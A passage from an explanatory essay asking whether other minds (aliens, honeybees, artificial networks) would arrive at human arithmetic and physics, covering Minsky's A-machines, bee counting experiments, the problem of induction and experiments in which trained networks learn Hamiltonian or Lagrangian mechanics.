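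Even if every mind had to accept each theorem it considered, minds might have little mathematics in common. To expect aliens to know about prime numbers, we need some reason to think they would come up with the idea.

### Minsky's small machines

Minsky thought an experiment had given him such a reason. He set out to explore all possible computing machines, starting with the smallest. He used the kind Alan Turing described in 1936, which moves along a tape and reads one symbol at a time. A finite list of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and what it does next.

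Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand of these machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating the same steps in a loop. The remaining few, the only ones that did anything interesting, all kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer, forever. Minsky called them "A-machines" and saw them as the seeds of arithmetic, because adding one repeatedly generates the whole numbers.

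Minsky inferred a *sparseness principle*, which holds that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the things tend to be identical. A short list of rules can have an enormous range of consequences, but there are very few short lists, so usually none of them produces a slightly altered version of those consequences. He therefore expected anything almost but not quite like counting to need a much more complicated machine. Simple things also tend to evolve first, so an evolving mind should find counting long before any rival to it.

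He supported this by trying to remove a number from arithmetic. Suppose we leave out 4, so that 5 comes straight after 3. Then 2 + 2 has to be 5, and 5 has to be even. Once we adjust everything else to match, we have only renamed the numbers. Dedekind's theorem explains why, because the adjusted system still fits Dedekind's description of the whole numbers.

Suppose instead that 139 and 145 are the same number. Then 6 equals 0, and 4 + 5 equals 3. This is arithmetic on a six-hour clock, and a shepherd who used it couldn't tell a flock of 139 sheep from a flock of 145.

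But clock arithmetic is a problem for Minsky's broader thesis that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated". A six-hour clock is simpler than a device that counts forever. A machine that repeats the same six steps is a six-hour clock, and Minsky put the machines that went in circles among the useless ones, so his sorting already reflected which kind of arithmetic he thought was worth having.

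The thesis is easier to defend against rivals that obey all the standard axioms of arithmetic. By Tennenbaum's theorem, no program can carry out addition in a non-standard model of those axioms, so an evolving mind could not find a procedure for it.

### Would other machines have given the same result?

Minsky's machines write on a tape, and adding a mark to the end of a row is one of the easiest things to do with a tape. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram studied a different kind of simple device, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. Some lengthen a black row by one cell at each step, much as an A-machine does. Others produce triangles nested inside triangles from a single black cell, and one produces a pattern so disorderly that programmers have used it to generate random numbers.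 If Minsky had begun with these devices, he would not have reported that all the interesting ones counted.

A theorem from the 1960s offers Minsky less support than it might seem to. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each worked on measuring how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages, that length differs by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for very long programs, but the translator may be far longer than a machine with only a handful of rules. For machines as small as Minsky's, the choice of language can therefore change which ideas come first.

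Minsky cited a program called AM because it had discovered many principles of arithmetic. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, gave it elementary ideas about sets and lists, and it reached numbers and primes by altering and combining these ideas. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which small changes to a short program often yield another meaningful piece of mathematics.

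An A-machine also falls well short of a mathematical idea, just as a tree adds a ring every year without any concept of number. Minsky acknowledged that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things have many variations, and that his arguments might cover only the early stages of a mind's evolution. His argument also requires counting to be simple for brains, not just for Turing machines, and how people and animals deal with number gives us some evidence about that.

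### Mathematics from the body

The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that human mathematics grows out of human bodies. On their account, people are born able to recognise very small numbers of things and build the rest of mathematics largely through metaphors, which apply conclusions about a familiar subject to a less familiar one.

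In one metaphor, numbers are collections of objects. Adding three pebbles to four makes the same pile as adding four to three, so 3 + 4 = 4 + 3. In another, numbers are places on a path. This makes better sense of zero, which is where the path starts. It also makes better sense of negative numbers, which lie in the opposite direction, since a pile can't contain a negative number of pebbles. Lakoff and Núñez think we understand infinity by imagining that an endless process has a final result. They conclude that the only mathematics we can know is a human one.

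A creature with different experiences might form different mathematical ideas. The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent jellyfish, alone in the depths of the Pacific, that sensed only motion, temperature and pressure. He thought it would have nothing to count because there would be no separate objects around it.

The usual reply is that where an idea came from doesn't settle whether claims that use it are true. August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves. Similarly, one child may learn 7 times 13 from pebbles and another from steps along a path, and both will get 91.

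Bodily experience also offers metaphors that we don't use for addition. When two clouds merge, we see one cloud, but we don't conclude that one and one make one. We teach addition with pebbles because pebbles stay separate when we put them together. This is a property of pebbles, and any creature that builds things out of parts will have to deal with objects that share it.

Lakoff and Núñez can accept much of this, because they don't regard mathematics as arbitrary. On their view, a metaphor determines what follows from it. Their account does little to undermine the claim that 91 is 7 times 13 whatever anyone believes. It more seriously challenges the claim that every intelligent being would discover this, and Atiyah's jellyfish might well not.

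### What honeybees can do

Bees and humans last shared an ancestor more than 600 million years ago. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, while a human has about 86 billion. If bees can also process numbers, that ability is less likely to be peculiar to the human brain.

Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, trained bees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee flew past a pattern of two or three items and then had to choose the arm of the maze whose pattern had the same number. According to *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, a review of such work, the bees still succeeded when the experimenters rearranged the items or replaced them with new ones. They chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time even when the first pattern was blue dots and the choice was between groups of yellow lemons. When choosing between three and four items,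 they could match a first pattern of three but did no better than chance with a first pattern of four. Gross and colleagues found that the bees also couldn't tell four from five or six, or five from six.

Later experiments were more ambitious:

- **Zero.** Experimenters rewarded bees for choosing whichever of two cards had fewer shapes. As the beekeeping site The Apiarist describes, the bees then preferred an empty card to one with shapes on it, and they did so more often when the other card had five or six shapes than when it had one or two.
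- **Addition and subtraction.** Scarlett Howard and colleagues taught fourteen bees that blue meant "add one" and yellow meant "take one away". A bee that saw two blue shapes, for example, then had to choose a card with three. It got sugar water if it was right and bitter quinine if it was wrong. After a hundred trials, the bees chose correctly about two times in three in tests that began with a number they had not started from in training. Guessing would have been right half the time.
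- **Symbols.** Howard also trained one group of bees to go from a character to the matching number of items, and another to go from the items to the character. RMIT University's *Bees can link symbols to numbers* reports that both groups learned their own task but neither could do it in reverse.

*Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* claims only that bees can learn to add or subtract one, and leaves open whether they could manage larger sums or multiplication.

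### Number or pattern?

A card with more shapes usually has more edges and a higher spatial frequency, meaning it alternates more often between light and dark. So a bee might learn to prefer busier patterns without noticing how many shapes there are.

In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues trained bees on cards commonly used in numerical cognition experiments. The bees did well, but further tests showed that they had learned visual cues rather than number. The researchers also built a model of a simple visual system that could learn the task from those cues alone.

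Even a bee that does respond to number may need no idea of it. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) simulated a circuit of four neurons and gave it what a bee would see while flying across a card. The circuit reliably estimated the number of items, mostly because the flight brought them into view in a convenient order. Vasas and Chittka suggest that bees may solve these tasks without concepts such as "more", "less" or "zero".

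In the latest contribution to the dispute, *Stimuli that fit* (*Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, 2026), Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues point out that earlier analyses of the cards left out low spatial frequencies, the broad differences between light and dark that bees rely on. They recalculated the cards' properties with these included and concluded that spatial frequency doesn't explain the bees' choices.

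Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* announced that "the verdict is in". Apimondia's *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026) quotes a more cautious comment, that the results make *some* of the proposed visual explanations insufficient. That seems closer to the truth. Several of the scientists who ran the original experiments also co-wrote the reanalysis, which is no reason to dismiss it, but an independent test would be desirable. The reanalysis rules out only one kind of cue, and it has no bearing on whether a circuit as simple as Vasas and Chittka's could be doing the counting.

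Some evidence suggests that bees also connect number with space. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* describes bees that had learned to visit a particular number of items and then saw identical displays of a new number on the left and right. They chose a side based on how the new number compared with the one they had learned. If this result holds up, the association between numbers and places that Lakoff and Núñez describe may not require a human body.

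### From bees to extraterrestrials

Monash Lens' *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life* explains a thought experiment that some of the bee researchers published in the journal *Leonardo*. Bees and humans have very different brains and evolved their complex societies separately, yet both can learn some mathematics. Extraterrestrials with sufficiently sophisticated brains might therefore be able to learn some too, and mathematics might serve as an interstellar language. The researchers also say that being able to add or subtract one "theoretically" allows bees to represent every whole number.

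The evidence that other intelligences would form the same mathematical ideas is thin. Bees and humans are not independent cases, because their common ancestor probably already had nerve cells and both evolved among objects that stay separate, such as flowers and stones. Humans also chose the problems, invented the symbols and rewarded the bees with sugar, so the experiments show that bees can learn these rules but not that they would arrive at them without training.

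(Bees do seem to use number a little on their own. In a field study that *Counting insects* describes, most bees looked for a feeder at the distance where they had last found it, but a clear minority searched after the right number of landmarks. In the laboratory, bees could keep track of up to four.)

The step from "add one" to every whole number is the weakest. A mind can add one to each of the first few numbers without grasping that the numbers go on forever. To have the whole numbers, it must be able to apply "add one" to its own last answer, however large, and get a new number every time, which no bee has shown any sign of doing.

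### People with few number words

Human beings don't all have exact ideas of large numbers either. The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon have number words built on tens, like English ones, but some adults can count only to about 20 while others can count well past 40. In 2022, Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi used this variation to test whether exact ideas of number depend on words. They compared thirty adults who shared a language and a way of life, whereas earlier researchers had mostly compared peoples who differ in many other ways.

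The researchers asked each person to put out as many objects as the experimenter had, and worked out the point at which that person stopped matching exactly and began to estimate. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* reports that both groups did fairly well when the matching was simple. In harder versions, people who could count only to about 20 seemed to switch to estimating once the quantity exceeded the highest number they could count to.

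This doesn't prove that the words produce the ability, since people who count higher may also have had more general practice with numbers. There is also some evidence against the idea. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of Aboriginal Australian children whose languages have no words for large exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne, often by using the spatial arrangement of the objects where the Melbourne children relied on words.

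So people may not need number words, but they do seem to need some method, such as reciting a list or pairing things off, to keep track of exactly how many things there are. Without one, humans and many other animals can distinguish very small numbers but only estimate larger ones, and estimates don't obey the laws of arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, adding one always gives a different number, but if 50 looks the same as 51, 51 the same as 52, and so on, we can get from 50 to 100 without noticing a difference at any step.

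The animal evidence therefore supports the first part of Minsky's story, that evolving creatures often come to respond to number, but it gives little support to the idea that they go on to discover arithmetic. Humans are the only species known to have discovered it, and not all humans have needed to.

### How much of mathematics have humans explored?

Even a species that did discover arithmetic could take it in many directions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) picture everything provable from a given set of axioms as a vast network of statements linked by steps of inference, and human mathematics as a thin "ribbon" running through it.

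They illustrate the size of the network with a deliberately silly example. Joining ten true statements in pairs with "and" in every possible way gives about 100 new ones. Repeating the process on those gives 10,000, then 100 million, and after seven rounds there are more statements than atoms in the observable universe. All of them are true, but none is worth knowing. Two civilisations exploring the network at random would almost certainly share nothing beyond the first few steps.

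Mathematicians don't explore at random, and Barkeshli and colleagues discuss the idea that they keep to regions where definitions can shorten long expressions and proofs. Writing a million as strokes takes a million strokes, while "1,000,000" takes seven digits. Definitions can build on other definitions, which multiplies the reduction in length. The longest proof in the main library for Lean, a proof-checking language, takes up about 600 lines. Written out in basic terms, it would have a length of around 10¹⁰⁴.

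This might revive Minsky's argument at a higher level. No physical mind could read a proof of that length, even if it thought a billion times faster than we do. So every mathematician, human or otherwise, has a reason to look for the regions of mathematics where definitions save the most work. If there are few such regions, different minds may well explore the same ones.

But nobody knows whether there are few. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine two groups of mathematicians who can't communicate with each other but can each question an all-knowing oracle, and they leave open whether the groups' mathematics would stay similar or diverge. They also acknowledge that how much work a proof takes depends on the formal system, the same difficulty Minsky faced in choosing his machines. If nothing in the network marks out the human ribbon, they say, mathematics may be more like art or engineering, shaped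 by what humans have found interesting and useful.

### An experiment with artificial mathematicians

Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, propose to test this by setting up many isolated communities of AI systems and letting each develop its own mathematics. The communities would differ in their training data, design, goals and permitted forms of reasoning. One might use a logic that tolerates contradictions, while another might do only empirical investigations. Researchers would look for "conceptual attractors", ideas that keep turning up despite the different starting points. Ideas that turned up in only some of the successful communities would be contingent, and Hadari and Koberda consider it possible that arithmetic is one of them.

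One proposal is to start small, with a few communities studying finite graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. The communities would begin with different vocabularies, memories and ways of cooperating, but they would have the same goals, and outsiders could check whether each community had reached them. Another possibility is to train systems only on mathematics from before a certain date and see whether they follow the path that human mathematicians took.

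Hadari and Koberda have not run any of these experiments, and they acknowledge the obstacles. If all the systems learned from human texts, they might agree because of those texts, a problem that also affects comparisons between trained neural networks. The choice of goals matters too. A community that has to find the shortest route through a network needs some way to compare lengths, so it would be unsurprising if it invented numbers. It would be more interesting if communities invented numbers for tasks that didn't seem to call for them.

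The hardest problem is translation. A community might have arithmetic in a form that no human recognises, so failing to find a translation doesn't show that there isn't one. Hadari and Koberda would therefore record each comparison as "present", "absent" or "unresolved". Suppose that 600 communities reach the goal, and researchers find arithmetic in 300, establish that 100 lack it and can't decide about the other 200. Arithmetic appears in 75 per cent of the decided cases, but the true figure for all 600 could be anywhere from 50 to 83 per cent, depending on how many of the undecided communities have it. The communities that researchers can't interpret are also the ones most likely to have a mathematics unlike ours.

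## Would other minds learn from experience as we do and find the same physics?

Two communities that invented the same arithmetic could still disagree about nearly everything they observed. Nobody can work out how fast a stone falls by proof alone. Physicists have to time some falls and infer how other stones will behave. This step from observed cases to unobserved ones is *induction*, and unlike a valid deduction, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Europeans, for example, saw only white swans for thousands of years before they came across black ones in Australia.

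### Three red balls

An urn holds ten balls, each either red or white. Someone takes out three without putting any back, and all three are red. How likely the next ball is to be red depends on what one believed about the urn beforehand, as Yudkowsky shows in *Inductive Bias* (2007). Suppose three people are watching:

- Ana thinks that a monkey filled the urn and that each ball independently had a 1/4 chance of being red. The three balls tell her nothing about the other seven, so she still says 1/4.
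- Ben thinks that every number of red balls from zero to ten was equally likely. Three reds suggest to him that the urn is mostly red, and he says 4/5.
- Clare knows that the urn began with five red balls and five white. Two of the remaining seven are red, so she says 2/7.

Before the first draw, Ben thinks the first three balls are equally likely to include zero, one, two or three reds, so he gives three reds a chance of 1/4. By the same reasoning, he gives four reds in a row a chance of 1/5. After seeing three reds, he therefore gives a fourth red a chance of 1/5 divided by 1/4, which is 4/5.

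All of these reasoners follow the rules of probability. Ben and Clare agree at the start that the first ball is as likely to be red as white, yet the same three balls shift their estimates in opposite directions. This can happen because a prior gives a probability to every possible sequence of draws, not only to the next one, and so determines in advance how the reasoner will respond to any result. We could find out who is right by asking how the balls got into the urn, but nobody can ask the equivalent question about the universe.

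Ben's answer is an instance of a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. Under the rule, something that has happened on all *n* occasions so far has a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening next time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Laplace assumed 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to one. The logician John Venn found the rule hard to take seriously, because someone who had seen a single shark with a pilot fish beside it would have to bet two to one that the next shark would have one too. Venn also asked which features of the first sighting, such as the ocean, the season or the species of shark, must recur for the next one to count as the same event.

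### Grue emeralds

Venn's question matters a great deal. In *Gruesome predictions*, Neth (2026) considers someone who is about to see two emeralds, each green or blue, and has no idea what to expect. It seems fair to treat all the possibilities equally, but there are several ways to do so.

One of them uses the word *grue*, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. In Neth's version, an emerald is grue if it is the first one observed and green, or the second one observed and blue. If a green emerald comes first and a blue one second, both are grue, but if the blue one comes first, neither is.

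| What the reasoner treats as equally likely | Green, green | Green, blue | Blue, green | Blue, blue | Chance of green after a green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Every number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Every number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Someone who assigns equal probability to every possible sequence of green and blue emeralds never learns from experience, so after 99 green emeralds they still think the hundredth is as likely to be blue as green. Someone who instead assigns equal probability to every possible number of green emeralds learns in the ordinary way. If they do this for the number of grue emeralds, they are counter-inductive about colour, because seeing a green emerald makes them expect a blue one.

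"Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition mentions the order of observation, but "green" might seem contrived for the same reason to people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen". They would have to define "green" as "grue if observed first and bleen if observed second".

A better objection is that the order in which we look at emeralds shouldn't affect their colour. With three emeralds, where "grue" means green if first and blue if later, the grue prior gives "green, blue, blue" a probability of 1/4 and "blue, blue, green" only 1/12, though each contains one green emerald. Anyone who thinks that order makes no difference has to reject it. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti takes this further. If order makes no difference and the sequence could go on forever, a green emerald can never make the next one less likely to be green. (Clare expected fewer reds only because her urn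 was running out of them.)

The assumption that order doesn't matter isn't a law of logic, though, and sometimes it is a bad assumption. Suppose the emeralds alternate between green and blue for as long as anyone watches. We would soon predict the next colour with confidence, but a reasoner who ignores order would see only that about half are green. Much of physics is about patterns in time, such as tides and orbits, so a physicist can't always ignore order.

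### Hume's problem

David Hume argued in 1739 that we can't justify our own inductive expectations, so it's unclear whether we could argue a counter-inductive reasoner out of hers. Induction seems to rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma about how to establish that principle. Pure reasoning can't establish it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Experience can't either, because an argument from past experience to the future already assumes the principle.

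A defender of induction may say that it has worked well so far, so it will probably go on working. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite pointed out that this argument uses the rule it is meant to support, but doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. But the counter-inductive reasoner has a matching argument. Her method has nearly always failed, so by her own rule it will probably succeed next time.

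The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we may trust a basic way of reasoning until we have a specific reason to doubt it, and that counter-induction's failures give us a reason to doubt it. This explains why we are entitled to keep using induction, but it won't persuade a counter-inductivist, because only someone who already reasons inductively takes past failures as a sign of more to come. Deduction has the same problem, since any argument for modus ponens has to use modus ponens. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue, Achilles keeps adding premises but never gets the Tortoise to accept the conclusion.

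In 1952, P. F. Strawson tried to dissolve the problem of induction by arguing that fitting one's beliefs to the evidence inductively is part of what "rational" means when we reason about matters of fact. He may be right about the word, but a counter-inductive machine could exist whether or not we called it rational.

Such a machine probably wouldn't last long. Quine remarked in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they can reproduce, and an engineer who wanted accurate predictions would scrap the machine. This is a good reason to expect surviving minds to make roughly the same inductions as we do about food, predators and falling rocks. It is a weaker reason to expect the same inductions about electrons, since no animal had to reason about electrons to survive. The argument also doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because it uses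 what happened to past creatures to predict what will happen to others.

### When evidence brings reasoners together

Reasoners with different priors often come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. The two inquirers who saw a coin land heads ten times ended up about 99.9 and 51 per cent sure that it had two heads. Ten more heads would take them to over 99.999 and about 99.9 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. A third inquirer who began by giving two heads a probability of exactly zero would never change their mind, however many heads they saw, because updating multiplies the prior and any multiple of zero is zero.

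David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two reasoners update by the rules of probability on the same endless stream of observations. If they agree about what is possible, in the sense that they give probability zero to the same sets of possible streams, each can be certain that their predictions will merge. This means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any claim about future observations shrinks towards zero as the observations come in.

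This condition is harder to meet when the observations never end. Suppose Ana and Ben watch an endless supply of balls instead of ten, and neither rules out any finite run of colours. Ana is certain that in the long run exactly a quarter of the balls will be red. Ben spreads his probability over every proportion from zero to one, so he gives each exact proportion, including a quarter, a probability of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them. If four balls in five keep coming up red, Ben's estimate will approach 4/5 while Ana's stays at 1/4.

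The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take. An inquirer who began by giving the two-headed coin a probability of one in 2^1,000,000 would need about a million heads to reach even odds. Some disagreements can't narrow at all until a certain date. If "grue" means green for emeralds first observed before 2100 and blue for those observed later, every emerald observed before 2100 fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

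Finally, the theorem shows only that the reasoners' predictions about their observations merge. If two theories predict the same observations, the theorem gives us no reason to think that their supporters will ever settle on one of them.

### Does simplicity favour the same theories for everyone?

We could avoid many of these problems if all reasoners favoured simple theories and agreed about which ones were simple. Solomonoff proposed halving a theory's prior weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes its predictions. Every theory whose predictions a computer could produce then gets some weight, so "always green" and "green until 2100" both remain possible, but the one with the shorter program starts with more weight.

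Different minds might write their programs in different languages. The result about translating between languages that weakened Minsky's argument, known as the *invariance theorem*, limits how much this can matter. Let K_A(*x*) and K_B(*x*) be the lengths of the shortest programs for *x* in two general-purpose languages, meaning that each can run any program that any computer can. Then for every *x*

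K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*.

Here the constant *c* is the length of a translator from B to A, and the same holds in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant. A theory's weights in the two languages therefore differ by a limited factor, and if one is above zero, so is the other. Technicalities aside, this satisfies Blackwell and Dubins's condition, so the predictions of Solomonoff's reasoners should eventually converge whichever languages they use.

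But the theorem allows the constant to be as large as we like. We could design a language in which the one-symbol program "0" means "each emerald is green or blue at random, like a coin toss", while every other program has to begin with a million 1s. The language is still general-purpose, because any ordinary program can follow the million 1s. A mind that used it would begin with odds of more than 2^1,000,000 to one against "all emeralds are green". Each green emerald is twice as likely on that theory as on the coin-toss theory, so the mind would need to see over a million of them before it thought it more likely than not that all emeralds are green.

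Such a language would waste an enormous amount of memory, so we can expect evolution and engineers to avoid it. That makes very large constants unlikely in practice, but no one has proved how small they will be. Actual minds also can't follow Solomonoff's recipe exactly, because no program can work out the length of the shortest program in every case.

### Numbers that don't depend on units

If another civilisation does learn from experience much as we do, some of its measurements should match ours exactly. A proton is about 1,836.15 times as heavy as an electron, whether the masses are measured in kilograms, pounds or alien units. The proton's mass in kilograms, about 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷, would mean nothing to aliens because humans invented the kilogram. Graham's example of a shared truth, the mass of a carbon atom, must therefore also be expressed as a ratio. Aliens could agree that an ordinary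 carbon atom is about 11.9 times as heavy as an ordinary hydrogen atom.

Stating the first ratio requires the concepts of proton and electron, but other unit-free facts require less theory. Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, including a red one and a blue-green one. The red wavelength is 1.35 times as long as the blue-green one, and anyone who can compare wavelengths can discover this without knowing what an atom is.

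Human physicists have explained that number in incompatible ways. In Niels Bohr's model of 1913, an electron circles the nucleus in one of several fixed orbits. In Erwin Schrödinger's theory of 1926, it has no definite path. Both theories give 1.35. Physicists kept the number when they replaced Bohr's model, so aliens could arrive at it too without having held either theory.

### One spring, three formulations

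Two theories can also differ without either being mistaken. Consider a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless track, attached to a spring of stiffness *k*. Let *x* be its distance from the resting point, *v* its velocity and *a* its acceleration.

*Newton.* The spring pulls the weight back with a force of −*kx*, and force equals mass times acceleration. So

*ma* = −*kx*.

*Lagrange.* We start with the energy of motion, ½*mv*², and subtract the energy stored in the spring, ½*kx*². This gives the Lagrangian, L = ½*mv*² − ½*kx*². Lagrange's equation says that the rate of change over time of ∂L/∂*v* equals ∂L/∂*x*, where ∂L/∂*v* means how fast L changes when only *v* changes. Here ∂L/∂*v* is *mv* and ∂L/∂*x* is −*kx*. Since *m* is constant, the rate of change of *mv* is *ma*, and again

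*ma* = −*kx*.

*Hamilton.* We *add* the two energies, and use momentum, *p*, in place of velocity. This gives the Hamiltonian, H = *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*². Hamilton has two equations. The rate of change of *x* is ∂H/∂*p*, which is *p*/*m*, so *p* = *mv*. The rate of change of *p* is −∂H/∂*x*, which is −*kx*. Putting these together, we get

*ma* = −*kx*.

Suppose the weight is one kilogram, the stiffness is four newtons per metre, and we let go ten centimetres from the resting point. Using any of the three formulations, we can calculate that the weight will return to its starting point after about 3.14 seconds. No experiment with this spring could give us evidence for one formulation over the others.

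The three versions still describe the world differently. Newton's describes forces acting from moment to moment. Lagrange's has an equivalent form that considers whole paths and picks out the actual one by comparing it with slightly different ones. Hamilton's follows the total energy. The match between them isn't perfect everywhere, since Newton's can treat friction as one more force, while the standard forms of the other two need an extra term. They also suggest different next steps. Schrödinger built his equation on Hamilton's version, while Richard Feynman's later approach to quantum mechanics grew out of Lagrange's. A species that knew only one version could therefore make the same predictions about springs as we do, but make its later discoveries in a different order.

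### Do aliens speak physics?

The particle physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner think the differences could go much deeper. Their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025) extends an equation that Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate how many civilisations we might be able to communicate with. *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* (Johnston, 2025) lists the factors they add: the chance that a civilisation does science, that we could communicate with it, that it asks questions that mean something to us, and that its answers would be useful to human science. The factors are multiplied together, so if any is zero, the estimate is zero.

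Whiteson told Lee (2025) that he wanted to argue both sides because many physicists assume that their way of doing things is the only one. He questions whether visitors from another star would need any science. People fermented drinks, farmed and worked metal for thousands of years without understanding why their methods worked, and Johnston suggests that the visitors might likewise come from a planet of blacksmiths.

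Trial and error works best when trials are quick. A smith whose sword cracks can try something else the same afternoon, but engineers whose ship fails halfway to another star may not find out for centuries. Starfarers would surely need accurate predictions about things they had never tried, but they would not necessarily need our explanations. For example, clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, as Einstein's theories of relativity predict. Engineers who didn't know those theories could have measured the drift and corrected for it.

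The book also considers what physics would be like for creatures with other senses. Some might be small enough to notice quantum effects in daily life, and others big enough to feel the pull of dark matter. These creatures would begin with different phenomena, and they might find obvious what we find baffling. But human physics has gone far beyond human senses. We can't see radio waves or feel dark matter, but we discovered radio waves with instruments and learned about dark matter from the way galaxies move. Tiny aliens could study planets indirectly too.

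Whiteson's most interesting doubt is about why we can understand the universe at all. Nobody knows what the most basic level of reality is like, or whether there is one. All our physics so far may describe simple patterns that emerge from something more complicated, and perhaps we notice only the patterns that interest us. He also gives the best reply, which is that aliens will find the same patterns if the simplicity comes from the way things average out. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet we can predict how it will behave in a balloon from its pressure, volume and temperature alone. We can do this because of how large numbers of molecules behave, which doesn't depend on how people think.

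That reply works well for any patterns that both species study, but it doesn't show that aliens will be curious about balloons. Some researchers doubt that very different creatures ever face the same question. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a dispute over whether a desert ant, which gets home by keeping track of distance and direction, is solving the same problem as a human navigator.

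The physicist Matt Strassler tends to agree with Whiteson. In *Event with Professor Daniel Whiteson on Monday November 17 at 7pm* (2025), he asks whether we would end up with much the same physics if history started over. Nobody can rerun human history, but researchers can easily rerun the training of a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs fit the data.

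### A thousand artificial physicists

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of one network to predict how simple physical systems move. The copies differed only in the random numbers they started with, and each copy counted as one "scientist".

Each scientist works in two stages. First, for each physical system, it learns a formula that turns position and velocity into a single quantity, which could be the Hamiltonian, the Lagrangian or something else. The second stage, which is the same for all systems, calculates how that quantity changes with position and velocity. It builds 172 expressions from the results and adds them up using learned weights to predict the acceleration. The formulas and weights make up the scientist's theory.

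First, Fu and colleagues trained fifty AI scientists on each of four systems separately: a weight on a spring, a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, and a spring whose weight moves at close to the speed of light. The theories were messy. One scientist used 42 significant expressions for the ordinary spring, when "minus the position" would have been enough. The proportions also varied a great deal between scientists. But when the researchers extracted the main pattern of variation in each scientist's expressions, most of the patterns matched closely, apart from a few that were mirror images of the rest, and they concluded that two AI scientists do agree.

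An appendix weakens that conclusion. For these simple systems, the main pattern mostly corresponds to the true acceleration. So any two scientists that predict the acceleration correctly would match on that pattern, whatever their theories, just as followers of Newton and Hamilton predict the same position for the weight.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained a thousand scientists on the ordinary spring, then added the other three systems one at a time, followed by two that they had made up. With each addition, fewer scientists had been right at every stage so far. Some that had failed on an easy system recovered when they met harder ones, presumably because more varied data ruled out more wrong theories. The surviving theories also became simpler, since each scientist came to rely on expressions that worked for all the systems.

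The researchers classified each scientist's theory by how its learned quantity combined the energy of motion with the stored energy. They called the theory Hamiltonian if the two had the same sign, as in H, and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs, as in L. On the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the scientists had a Hamiltonian theory. Once the researchers added gravity and the later systems, the share with Lagrangian theories grew. So scientists with the same design and the same data could still split into groups with different theories.

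We can't decide between the groups from the spring alone, because both get the same acceleration, which is −*x* if *m* and *k* are both 1. A scientist that has learned H gets this from −∂H/∂*x*, and one that has learned L gets it from ∂L/∂*x*. The results match because the *x*² term has opposite signs in H and L.

The later shift is largely due to how the researchers presented the data. They described motion by position and velocity, which suits Lagrange's equation. Hamilton's equations use momentum, which is no longer mass times velocity close to the speed of light. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate Hamiltonian theory was impossible in their coordinates, and that the result is therefore not very surprising. They suggest letting the scientists choose their own coordinates, which would be a fairer test.

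They also measured how closely the final theories matched each formulation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, the Lagrangian scored 0.97 and the Hamiltonian 0.73. For the near-light-speed spring, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.9999 and 0.9995. They say there appears to be no third description of classical mechanics, at least among theories built from the 172 expressions. Since humans chose those expressions with the two known formulations in mind, the experiment can't show what a physicist with other tools would find.

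The order of the lessons also mattered. Scientists that began with the ordinary spring kept using expressions containing the position to explain other systems. When the researchers put the harder systems first, the scientists relied more on velocity and on how their learned quantity changed with position. Human physicists began with falling stones and planetary motion, and they may have kept some habits from this start that a species with a different one would never have picked up.

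## What does agreement among trained neural networks show?

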